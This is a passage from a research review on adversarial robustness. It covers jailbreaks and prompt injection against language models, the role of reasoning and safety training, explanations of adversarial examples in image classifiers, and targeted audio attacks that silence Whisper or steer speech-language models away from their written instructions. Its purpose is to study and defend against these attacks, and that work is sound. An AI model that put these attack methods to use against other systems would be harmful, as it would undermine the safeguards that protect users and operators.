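Gaps in training also cause mistakes on harmless tasks. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues argued that a system trained to predict the next word will do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter. One of their tests was a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, which a short program can decode perfectly. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025).

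Bayes' rule gives a simple version of the reasoning:

P(message | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | message) × P(message)

The first factor on the right is how well a possible message fits the letters on the page, and the second is how common such a message is. When the model is uncertain about the letters, the second factor determines the result, and the model tends towards a familiar sentence. This usually helps with a misspelt question, because the writer usually meant the familiar reading. A more capable model is less uncertain about the letters and relies less on guessing, which is one reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

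Training models to reason at length before they answer has partly fixed their failures on unusual input. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained this way. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task, almost as reliably as from the first letters. On the ciphers, however, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

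Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, make the main case for reasoning as a defence. They start from a weakness of adversarial training, which looks for the model f that achieves

min over f of E[ max over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y) ].

Here x is an input, y the right answer, L the loss, and T the set of changes that leave the right answer unchanged. A perturbation budget defines T for images. For language, people can often judge whether a particular change belongs in T, but nobody can search all possible changes in advance. Developers therefore train against the attacks they know about, and attackers find others. Longer reasoning does not require anyone to specify T. It also tends to improve performance on ordinary tasks, whereas adversarial training often reduces it.

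In one OpenAI experiment, a model had to do arithmetic while ignoring a marked passage that an attacker controlled. The attacker filled the passage with examples of sums with the answer 42. When asked for 66 × 53, the model considered answering 42 in its written reasoning, but recognized that the examples were inside the passage it had to ignore and answered 3,498. OpenAI had not trained the model against this attack. On many tasks of this kind, the attacks' success rates fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

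Zaremba and colleagues are careful about how much this shows. They list four things a model needs in order to respond safely under attack:

1. It can separate its input into parts, such as instructions and data.
2. Someone has written rules that say what it should do.
3. It knows those rules.
4. It can apply them to cases unlike those in its training.

They claim that reasoning helps with the fourth but do not address the other three. They compare this to a court, where more time makes judges better but does not improve a badly drafted law. When the rules were ambiguous, attackers could often find a wording that the rules arguably allowed, and longer reasoning did not reliably stop them.

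Mismatched generalisation causes failures on the fourth item, so the two views overlap there. A model that first writes out an encoded request in plain language has turned an unfamiliar input into a familiar one, and its existing safety training may then be enough. If so, the ability to decode the request, which made the model vulnerable, can also help protect it. This works only if the model uses its reasoning to check the request. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, also found that more reasoning made models less robust when the reasoning steps were exposed.

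The last argument for the growing-ability view concerns filters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading models by trying to get past them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. Finding a general way to extract answers about biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than 7 hours on the later one. Improvements like this followed better safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known weaknesses. AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

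In the same report, AISI found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, which counts against the view that safety comes with ability alone. It attributes differences in safeguards mainly to how much effort companies put into them. AISI also warns that a more able model can be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or encoding that the monitoring model cannot. Two years earlier, Wei and colleagues had argued for parity between safeguards and model ability on the same grounds.

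Later work partly supports the growing-ability view. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on safety training, suggests that recent models resist attacks better because they reason about safety rules, have faced extensive outside testing and have several layers of defence. Only the first is clearly a matter of ability. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) had models shop on simulated websites that promoted some products over others through sponsored listings, late fees and similar devices. Models with more reasoning generally chose better, but on the largest site even GPT-5.6-Sol at high effort bought the best product in none of 50 attempts, compared with 90% when the same site promoted nothing. The model could evidently do the task, so general competence did not guarantee robustness.

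### A flaw shared with classifiers?

Neither view requires language models to have the weakness that makes image classifiers easy to fool. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that language models might have it. In their work on images, they considered the set of all images that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a class occupy roughly 20. A set with so many dimensions lies close to almost any image, so a small change to the image is enough to reach it.

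Their extension to language is a conjecture, made in a few sentences at the end of the paper. They think it likely that, for any next token, exponentially many sequences of gibberish would lead a model to predict it with high probability. They did not measure this in a language model. Their closest test used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and varied the images, not the text. The set of images that CLIP matched to a caption of random letters was about as high-dimensional as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

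The conjecture is plausible because there are so many possible sequences. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. If only one in 10⁶⁰ made a model confident of a particular next token, there would still be 10³⁴ of them, far too many for any training set to include. However, the argument about images also requires the misleading inputs to be close to ordinary ones, and a string of gibberish is not a slightly altered version of a question someone would ask. Even if the conjecture is true, it would show only that a search could find meaningless text that steers a model, not that every ordinary question has an innocent-looking variant that misleads it.

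### What each account predicts

The proponents have stated some of the predictions in this table. Others, including most of the last row, are inferences from what they say.

| Account | Rare but natural input, against input found by deliberate search | Effect of added training | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: training did not reach the input | Both cause failures to the extent that they differ from the training data | Closes the gap for the forms it covers; widens it if it adds ability without safety | Helps if it turns the input into a familiar form, otherwise little |
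| Growing ability: failures are lapses that better models avoid | Failures on natural input fade first; searches take longer and succeed less | General training helps, even without examples of the attack | Reduces failures of many kinds, provided the rules are clear |
| Shared flaw: language models resemble image classifiers (conjecture) | Natural input causes few failures, but a strong enough search still finds many | Narrows the gap, but a new search finds more failures | Makes searching harder without ending its success |

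Progress from one model to the next is only weak evidence for either of the first two rows over the other, because developers usually add ability and safety training together. Zaremba and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the length of reasoning within the same model. Comparing natural input with input found by search doesn't settle the question either. Franco (2026) found in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* that fixed disguises almost never worked on recent Anthropic models, that attacks which adapted to the model's replies still sometimes worked, and that the newest model was not the most robust. Either a shared flaw or safety training that covered the well-known disguises but missed the new ones would produce the first two results.

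The effects of training and reasoning may also depend on each other. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that reasoning helps more when the training data resembles the parts of the attacked input. The paper compares three versions of a model that reads images. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on ordinary images by about ten points in all three, but on altered images only the two versions with adversarial training showed a clear gain of that size. If the same holds for text, longer reasoning will not make up for training that did not cover such input, because a model has to partly understand a request before it can reason about it.

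## Do image classifiers fail for one reason?

Explanations are easier to test on image classifiers than on language models, because researchers can build a small network whose contents they know, change one property and see whether its errors change. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues showed that adversarial changes to photographs can carry real evidence about the wrong class, but it did not rule out other causes. Researchers have also blamed the way a network stores its features, the shape of the set of images it assigns to a class, and ordinary mistakes on noisy images.

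### How small pushes add up inside a network

Each layer of a network turns the image into a list of numbers, and a feature such as "fur" corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. It can hold more if the directions overlap slightly, and the overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. This is superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction fᵢ of length 1, the layer's reading for feature j is

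aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (fᵢ · fⱼ), summed over all the other features i.

The dot product fᵢ · fⱼ measures how much two directions overlap. It is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. The terms after the first are interference.

Suppose 50 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. An ordinary image might activate one of the 50 at full strength, which adds 0.1 to the target's reading, and the network can learn to ignore readings below, say, 0.2. An attacker who raises all 50 by only 0.05 each adds

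50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25,

so the target feature now seems to be present. This is the arithmetic of the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, moved inside the network.

The overlap helps the attacker much more when the limit applies to each feature separately than when it applies to the L2 size of the whole change. If no feature may move by more than 0.05, pushing the target alone adds 0.05, and pushing the other 50 as well brings the total to 0.30, six times as much. If the L2 size is limited instead, the best mixture of pushes adds only about 22% more than pushing the target alone.

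### Turning superposition up and down

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on a toy network that had to compress 100 features into 20 internal units and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often features were active in the data. Rarely active features seldom interfere with each other, so the network stores more of them. Across 30 networks, those that stored more features per unit were more vulnerable to small changes, apart from a dip in vulnerability where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Making features rarer also changes the test inputs, which is a weakness of the design. Gorton and Lewis expect this to work against their result, since an attacker has fewer ways to exploit an input with fewer active features.

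They then tested the reverse, whether adversarial training reduces superposition. Training on an even mixture of ordinary and adversarially altered inputs reduced the number of features per unit. In the examples they examined, the average interference between features was about twice as high in an ordinary network as in an adversarially trained one. Some adversarially trained networks were more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so it probably matters which features overlap as well as how many.

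Gorton and Lewis could run only the second experiment on a real image classifier, ResNet18, because they had no method for raising or lowering superposition in a real network. They compared versions of ResNet18 that had gone through adversarial training at different strengths. They also could not measure superposition directly, so they trained a sparse autoencoder on each version. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rebuild the first one's internal activity from a few features at a time. It did so more accurately for the more robust versions, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that the measure has untested confounds. For instance, activity concentrated in a few directions might be easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlap.

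They also counted active features in ResNet18. In the last group of layers, an attack using many small gradient steps raised the average count from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attackers exploit interference. A single-step attack raised it only to 128. Single-step attacks also fool ordinary networks, so not every adversarial error requires a large increase in active features.

If superposition causes the errors, adversarial training should reduce superposition wherever the training works. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that it sometimes does not. The effect depends on the task's complexity relative to the network's capacity.

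Elimadi offers a reason why superposition and adversarial vulnerability sometimes fall together. Adversarial training makes the network drop non-robust features, like the 70 weak ones in Elimadi's toy data, so it has fewer features to store. When all 100 features were equally strong, adversarial training still made the network drop more features than ordinary training did, and the dropped ones tended to interfere more with the rest. On this account, lower superposition is a by-product of dropping features, so it may not be the cause of a network's robustness. The evidence comes only from toy models, at four settings that Elimadi chose from the range where adversarial training consistently dropped more features.

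### Sufficient but not necessary

Predicting the exact form of an attack is a more demanding test of the interference explanation. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which each input number counts as evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. This let them recompute the right answer after any change to the input, and they counted an attack as successful only if the right answer had stayed the same. Their network had fewer internal dimensions than classes, so the classes had to overlap.

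For a linear network like theirs, the most efficient change from class j to class k is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ),

where W converts the input into internal numbers, and wₖ and wⱼ are the directions in which the network reads evidence for the two classes. Because of the overlap, the best attack also changes inputs that are evidence for quite different classes. Changes found by an ordinary gradient search matched the formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction.

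The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula holds for any linear network, with or without overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the weakness. The interventions are more convincing. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at any size of change they tested. Robust accuracy fell when they kept the dimensions fixed and added classes.

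They then inserted a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. In one example, a change to an image that switched the label from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", consistent with how those classes overlapped in the narrow layer. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. The narrowest networks classified only 58.7% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the widest. However, a similar pattern appeared without any narrow layer when stronger regularisation confined the network's activity to fewer dimensions.

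Attacks on the ten-dimensional version still succeeded, although interference between classes explained little about them. Stevinson and colleagues therefore call superposition sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. An attack search finds whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, and in a network with enough dimensions for its classes, that weakness may be something other than interference.

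### The set of images called "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues look at the network from the outside. They call the set of images that it assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence its perceptual manifold for that class. To sample this set, they start from random noise and adjust it until the network's confidence passes 90%. They then calculate how much the samples vary along each of 3,072 independent directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are those variances, the participation ratio is

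(Σ λ)² / Σ λ².

The ratio measures how many directions matter. It is 10 when all the variance is spread evenly over ten directions. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates.

This measure produced the figure of about 3,060 dimensions for a standard CIFAR-10 network. It gives about 10 for the photographs of a class. The earlier figure of roughly 20 for the photographs comes from a second measure, which is based on distances between neighbouring samples and gives at least 500 for the network. Most of the images in the network's "cat" set look like television static to a person.

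If a small change can move any image into one of these sets because the sets have high dimension, more robust networks should have sets of lower dimension that lie further from other images. Both predictions held across 18 networks of differing robustness. The most robust network had a participation ratio of about 250, still far above the figure for photographs. Samples from a few of the classes with the lowest ratios, such as horse (140), dog (133) and deer (80) in one network, began to look like the animals.

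Salvatore and colleagues connect dimension with distance using a toy model in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in the space of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid includes the term (3,072 − d)/6, so it shrinks as d grows. In their simulations, it fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, and the usual budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of at most 1.74. The toy model reproduces the trend but doesn't explain why such small changes are enough.

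The correlation doesn't establish the cause either, because nobody had trained any of the 18 networks to shrink its sets. Adversarial training could have changed the dimension and the robustness separately, or made the network robust and thereby shrunk the sets. The distance prediction is also close to a restatement of robustness, since a network resists small changes when the other classes' sets are far away. The 90% threshold may not select comparable images across networks. Robust networks typically give only 60–70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly, so for them the threshold selects unusually extreme images.

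High dimension alone doesn't make a classifier fragile, because the position of the decision boundary also matters. Suppose a classifier calls an image "bright" if its average pixel value is above 0.6 and "dark" otherwise. Bright images can vary in every pixel, so the "bright" set extends in all 3,072 dimensions. But to move an image with an average of 0.3 into that set, an attacker has to raise the average by 0.3, which is nearly ten times what a budget of 8/255 allows.

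### Errors in noise

It may be that adversarial examples need no special explanation. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from the less surprising fact that classifiers sometimes misread images with random noise added. For a linear classifier, the rate of such mistakes fixes the distance to the nearest error exactly:

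d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each value, μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 from the original. The noisy copies are about 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54 from it. A classifier that gets 99% of those copies right must therefore have an error more than 20 times closer to the original than they are.

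The reason is geometrical. The noisy copies lie near the surface of a sphere centred on the original image, and the linear boundary is a plane that cuts off part of the sphere. In 3,072 dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface is close to its equator, so even a plane that cuts off only 1% of the surface passes near the original image.

Ford and colleagues checked whether deep networks behave in the same way. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest adversarial example. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that example was close to the linear prediction for most images, though individual cases could be further off. The network misread 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph as "miniature poodle", so the linear prediction put the nearest image with that label at a distance of 0.246.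 A search for that label found one at 0.189, and a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024.

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for every classifier. If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, so no other shape does better for the same error rate. The theorem applies to noisy images, not clean ones. All five networks they measured were already close to the limit, so the only way to make them much more robust around noisy images is to reduce their error rate in noise. This is hard to do. A network trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

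If errors on noisy images and adversarial errors have the same cause, a remedy for either should help with both. Adversarial training made networks more accurate on noisy images, and training on noise made them somewhat more resistant to adversarial changes. Several published defences that other researchers had already broken did not improve accuracy on noisy images, which suggests that testing on noise is a simple way to spot a defence that only looks effective. But the link does not always hold. One network adversarially trained on handwritten digits resisted small changes but was no more accurate in noise, because its decision boundaries were far from flat. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast.

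The noise account explains how close errors lie to the original image once a network misclassifies some noisy images, but it doesn't explain why the network misclassifies them.

### What transfers between networks

A good account should also explain why a change made to fool one network often fools another, and why it often doesn't. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, altered 1,000 photographs to fool a ResNet-50, limiting the changes to 16/255, and tested them on other networks. The table below gives the attack success rates. VGG-16 is an older design of the same general type as ResNet-50, while the transformer is built quite differently.

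| How they computed the change | ResNet-50 (attacked directly) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten smaller steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten smaller steps, steadied with gradients from nearby images | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% |

Taking more steps slightly more than doubled the success rate on the ResNet-50 but reduced it on the other two networks. Part of the change to the image evidently exploits peculiarities of one network, and part exploits something the networks share. Nakkiran's constructed examples exploit only the peculiarities of one network.

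The theory of non-robust features attributes the shared part to the training data, from which both networks learn the same faint patterns. The superposition account also traces it to the data. In the synthetic task of Stevinson and colleagues, networks trained on unrelated inputs arranged their features differently each time, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes' inputs tended to occur together in a fixed pattern, every network arranged its features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. High transfer between networks trained on similar photographs therefore fits both accounts.

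Architecture also affects whether adversarial examples transfer between models. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that one attack's transfer depended more on whether two detectors had the same underlying network, while another's depended more on whether they had the same pretraining and training data. A low transfer rate may therefore mean only that the two detectors differ, not that the target is robust.

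Transfer also does not show that two networks have the same internal representations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that give identical answers but whose internal representations differ by a rotation. Any altered image that fools one must fool the other, but a change made directly to one network's internal representation usually will not transfer. In experiments on image classifiers, noise optimised on the image likewise transferred, while noise optimised on the internal representation did not. This is consistent with Stevinson and colleagues' account, because a rotation does not change the overlaps between features.

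The accounts based on noise and on perceptual manifolds explain little about transfer. Knowing that an error is 0.23 away does not give its direction, and two networks with equally large "cat" sets could have different nearest points. To explain transfer, both accounts must also assume that similar data produce similar boundaries.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that image changes made to fool one adversarially trained network transfer well to others, apparently because these networks all rely on the same meaningful regions of the image. Shared weaknesses can therefore involve parts of the image that a person would also look at. This fits the formal definition of a non-robust feature, which requires only that a permitted change can reverse the feature, but not the popular version, in which the failures come from patterns nobody can see.

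### Testing the changes on people

The theorem used by Ford and colleagues applies to any classifier. People also misclassify noisy images, so they presumably have adversarial examples too, though not necessarily the same ones as networks. If the same altered images do mislead both, the alterations must contain something that isn't specific to networks.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed altered photographs to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flickering patterns that cut short further processing. The viewers then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The changes to the photographs were visible and, at 32/255, large by the standards of this research. As a control, the researchers turned each adversarial pattern upside down before adding it to the photograph, which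 kept its strength and texture but made it almost harmless to networks. Viewers made more errors with the upright patterns than with the inverted ones, so the loss of image quality cannot be the whole explanation. In another condition, neither label was correct. For example, viewers had to label an airplane as a cat or a dog. They chose the label that the pattern was designed to produce more often than they would have by chance. Without a time limit, people generally identified the images correctly.

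Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. (Their first experiment, with brief exposures, has the same numbers of participants as the 2018 study, in total and in each comparison, so it is probably not independent evidence.) In the most telling version, people saw two copies of one photograph, say of an omelette, with one copy changed toward "cat" and the other toward a different class, such as "truck". They judged which copy looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. Their answers shifted with the question in the direction that the networks predicted, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2/255. At that size, however, people gave the predicted answer only 52% of the time, where guessing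 would give 50%, while a network not used to make the changes gave it 85.3% of the time.

Earlier work had produced conflicting results. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could anticipate the labels machines would give to a wide range of such images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* replied that people were making educated guesses from superficial cues such as colour, and that agreement fell to near chance under better controls. That objection applies less to the paired design, because both copies come from the same photograph and people respond differently to the same pair when asked different questions.

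These findings favour the view that adversarial changes contain some real evidence about the target class. If the changes were pure interference, people would have no reason to find an omelette more cat-like, unless the brain happened to store its features in a similar arrangement to the networks'. But both teams computed their changes against several networks at once, which tends to produce patterns that many networks share rather than the quirks of one. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the part of an ordinary attack that fails to transfer to other networks. They also don't explain why networks give so much weight to evidence that barely affects people.

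Robust networks do not necessarily categorize images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with 1,008 images, each generated to make two robust classifiers confidently disagree. One might answer "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Other people's majority choice predicted an individual's choice 85.0–86.8% of the time, while the four classifiers in the study predicted it 48.6–51.3% of the time.

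The second result is less damning than it sounds, because the four classifiers had to average 50%. Whenever one classifier in a pair matches a person's choice, the other cannot. The experiment does show that none of the four did noticeably better than the rest. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compared networks with recordings from monkeys' visual cortex. Networks with similar adversarial training closely resembled one another but were no more similar to the monkeys' visual cortex than ordinary networks were. Robust networks seem to converge on a way of classifying that differs from ours.

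### Which accounts can be true together

Two toy cases show that no single cause is necessary for adversarial errors. In the synthetic task of Stevinson and colleagues, every input number is real evidence about the class, and the errors appear only when the network has to store classes in overlapping representations. In the earlier example of a classifier with one strong measurement and one faint but reliable one, nothing overlaps, and the classifier is fragile because relying on the faint measurement improves its accuracy. Real photographs contain faint predictive patterns and real networks store more features than they have dimensions, so both causes could contribute to the same error.

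The noise account is compatible with either account. In the two-measurement example, an average input lies 0.125 from the boundary of the best classifier. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 on each measurement would make the classifier misclassify that input about 0.6% of the time, and the formula of Ford and colleagues converts 0.6% back into 0.125. The classifier makes these mistakes because it relies on a non-robust feature, and the distance to the adversarial example can be calculated from how often it makes them, so the two accounts describe the same weakness.

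The perceptual manifold account is harder to reconcile with the others. Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because robust networks shrink the entire set of images they assign to a class rather than merely ignoring certain patterns. This is a reasonable objection, since a network that only stopped using a pattern would still let images vary along it, and the set would not shrink. Their measurements are compatible with the other accounts as a description of what robust networks have in common. Their stronger claim, that high dimension is the fundamental reason for adversarial examples, competes with Gorton and Lewis's suggestion that superposition may be the primary cause. Neither group has varied its proposed cause in isolation in a full-sized classifier.

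The accounts of non-robust features and superposition also disagree about whether a pattern's robustness depends on the network. For Ilyas and colleagues, it depends only on the data and the changes an attacker may make. Stevinson and colleagues think the same pattern could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the class, and non-robust in one that does not. If they are right, a network with more room to store patterns might keep some of the predictive ones that networks now lose in adversarial training.

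## Do small changes work on speech recognisers and through cameras?

In the photograph experiments, the network read an image file and chose one class from a list. A speech recogniser writes out a sentence, so an attacker who wants a particular sentence must make it output a long run of chosen letters rather than one wrong label. A recogniser in a phone or a car also gets its input through a microphone or a camera, which may distort or lose a faint change.

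### How loud is a small change?

A digital recording is a list of numbers, as an image is. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, used recordings with 16,000 numbers per second. They compared a change δ with the recording x in decibels (dB):

20 · log₁₀(peak of δ) − 20 · log₁₀(peak of x)

The result is negative when the change is quieter than the recording, and every 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude. At −31 dB, the peak of the change is about 1/35 of the recording's. This measure is the L-infinity norm on a logarithmic scale. On the same scale, the usual limit of 8/255 on changes to an image is about −30 dB for a picture that uses the whole brightness range.

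Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, a neural-network speech recogniser, with white-box access. DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames per second and, for each frame, gives a probability for every letter, a space and a blank. It produces a transcript by merging repeated letters and then removing the blanks, so "c c a – t t" becomes "cat". Many sequences of these symbols lead to the same sentence, and the loss is the negative logarithm of their total probability. They searched for a quiet change to the recording that made this loss small for a sentence of their choice.

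"Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text" tested an attack on DeepSpeech using 100 recordings, with ten wrong target sentences for each, and counted a success only if the transcript matched the target exactly. Every attempt succeeded. The added sound was on average 31 dB quieter than the recording, and between 15 and 45 dB quieter in 95% of cases. Making DeepSpeech transcribe speech as silence was easier, and sound more than 45 dB quieter than the recording was enough. Making it transcribe classical music as a chosen sentence was harder, and the added sound was on average only 20 dB quieter than the music.

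A single gradient step often fools an image classifier. On the speech recogniser DeepSpeech, it could cause an arbitrary mistake but could not produce a chosen sentence. The loss fell at first and then levelled off. Carlini and Wagner concluded that DeepSpeech is too nonlinear for one step to work, so the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues described in image classifiers explains less about speech recognisers.

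### Hiding a change under a louder sound

A change of −31 dB is quiet, but people can often hear it. Even a faint hiss is obvious during a pause. Loud sounds can mask, or hide, quieter ones that are close to them in frequency or that come just before or after them, so a much stronger sound can go unnoticed next to a loud vowel. MP3 compression uses a model of masking to decide which parts of a sound it can store less accurately. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) used the same kind of model to make adversarial sounds less noticeable.

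Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used masking by frequency only. For each stretch of about an eighth of a second, they calculated how loud an added sound could be at each frequency before a listener would notice it. Their search then minimised a penalty along with the recogniser's loss:

penalty = average over frequencies k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

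Here p(k) is the level of the change at frequency k, and θ(k) is the masking threshold there, both in decibels. If the threshold is 45 dB at one frequency and 10 dB at another, a 40 dB change at the first adds nothing to the penalty, while a 20 dB change at the second adds 10 to the sum. This stage of the search set no fixed limit on the overall loudness of the change.

Qin and colleagues altered 1,000 recordings to make Lingvo, then a leading speech recogniser, transcribe each one as a chosen wrong sentence of similar length. Lingvo produced the chosen sentence exactly in all 1,000 cases, but it got only 58.6% of the sentences entirely right when the recordings were unaltered.

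They also recruited 80 online listeners, who reported background noise in 19% of the unaltered recordings and 23% of the masked ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The figure was 66% for recordings altered with Carlini and Wagner's method. When listeners heard an original and its masked version side by side, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Masked changes are therefore very hard to notice in a single recording but sometimes audible in a direct comparison.

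Decibel limits remain common because they are easy to compute. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) tests its defence against changes 30 dB below the speech. It also tests against an attack shaped by a model of human hearing, because a change can be quiet overall and still be audible.

### Whisper and speech language models

OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on a very large amount of transcribed speech and handles ordinary noise well. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether it also handles changes computed to cause errors. They measured each change by its L2 size relative to the recording, so a change 40 dB below the speech is 1/100 of its size. The table gives word error rates for the multilingual versions of Whisper. The word error rate is the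 number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, so it can exceed 100%.

| Whisper model | Unaltered speech | Random noise as strong as the speech | Computed change at 1/100 of the speech's strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| Medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| Large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% |

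At every size, the computed change did slightly more harm than random noise 100 times as strong. In the linear toy case, an aligned change's advantage over a random one was the square root of the number of inputs, which would be 400 for a ten-second recording, so a factor of 100 is plausible. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) also treats resistance to noise and echo separately from resistance to deliberate changes.

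Olivier and Raj could also make the largest Whisper model write a sentence of their choice for 82.4% of recordings, though they tried only 17. Changes 45 dB quieter than the speech made the medium-sized model misidentify the language, which pushed its word error rate above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian. As a defence, Olivier and Raj added random noise to each input before transcription. With the base model, this cut the error rate under the 40 dB attack from 80.4% to 21.4%, but raised it on unaltered speech from 3.4% to 9.6%.

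Most of these attacks need a new calculation for each recording, which is impractical against live speech. A fixed sound avoids this problem. *Muting Whisper* (2024) presents a 0.64-second sound that makes Whisper return an empty transcript when placed before almost any speech. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) explains that the sound makes the model produce the end-of-transcript marker first.

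The same approach works on language models that accept speech. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025), fixed sounds silenced a model or made it perform a different task from the one in its written instructions, with success rates above 95%. Some of the sounds worked only when the speaker was of a certain gender or spoke a certain language. The success rates don't measure whether a listener would notice the extra sound or find it suspicious. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) describes a denial-of-service attack on models that take in and produce speech. The attack still worked when the researchers added a little random noise, but weakened as the noise approached the size of the attack's change to the audio.

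An altered recording can also sound natural without being close to the original. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) changes the features that a speech model extracts from a recording, then synthesises new audio from them. The paper reports substantial transcription errors with no noticeable loss of speech quality. Whisper-large also had a word error rate of 52.96% on recordings altered to fool the much smaller Whisper-small. A limit on how much the waveform changes would describe this attack poorly.

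### From a file to a room

None of Carlini and Wagner's altered recordings worked after playback through a loudspeaker. Even a little random noise could stop them from working. The alterations had to be about 10 dB louder to survive the noise, and about 15 dB louder to survive MP3 compression. A room also adds noise, weakens the sound with distance and mixes it with echoes.

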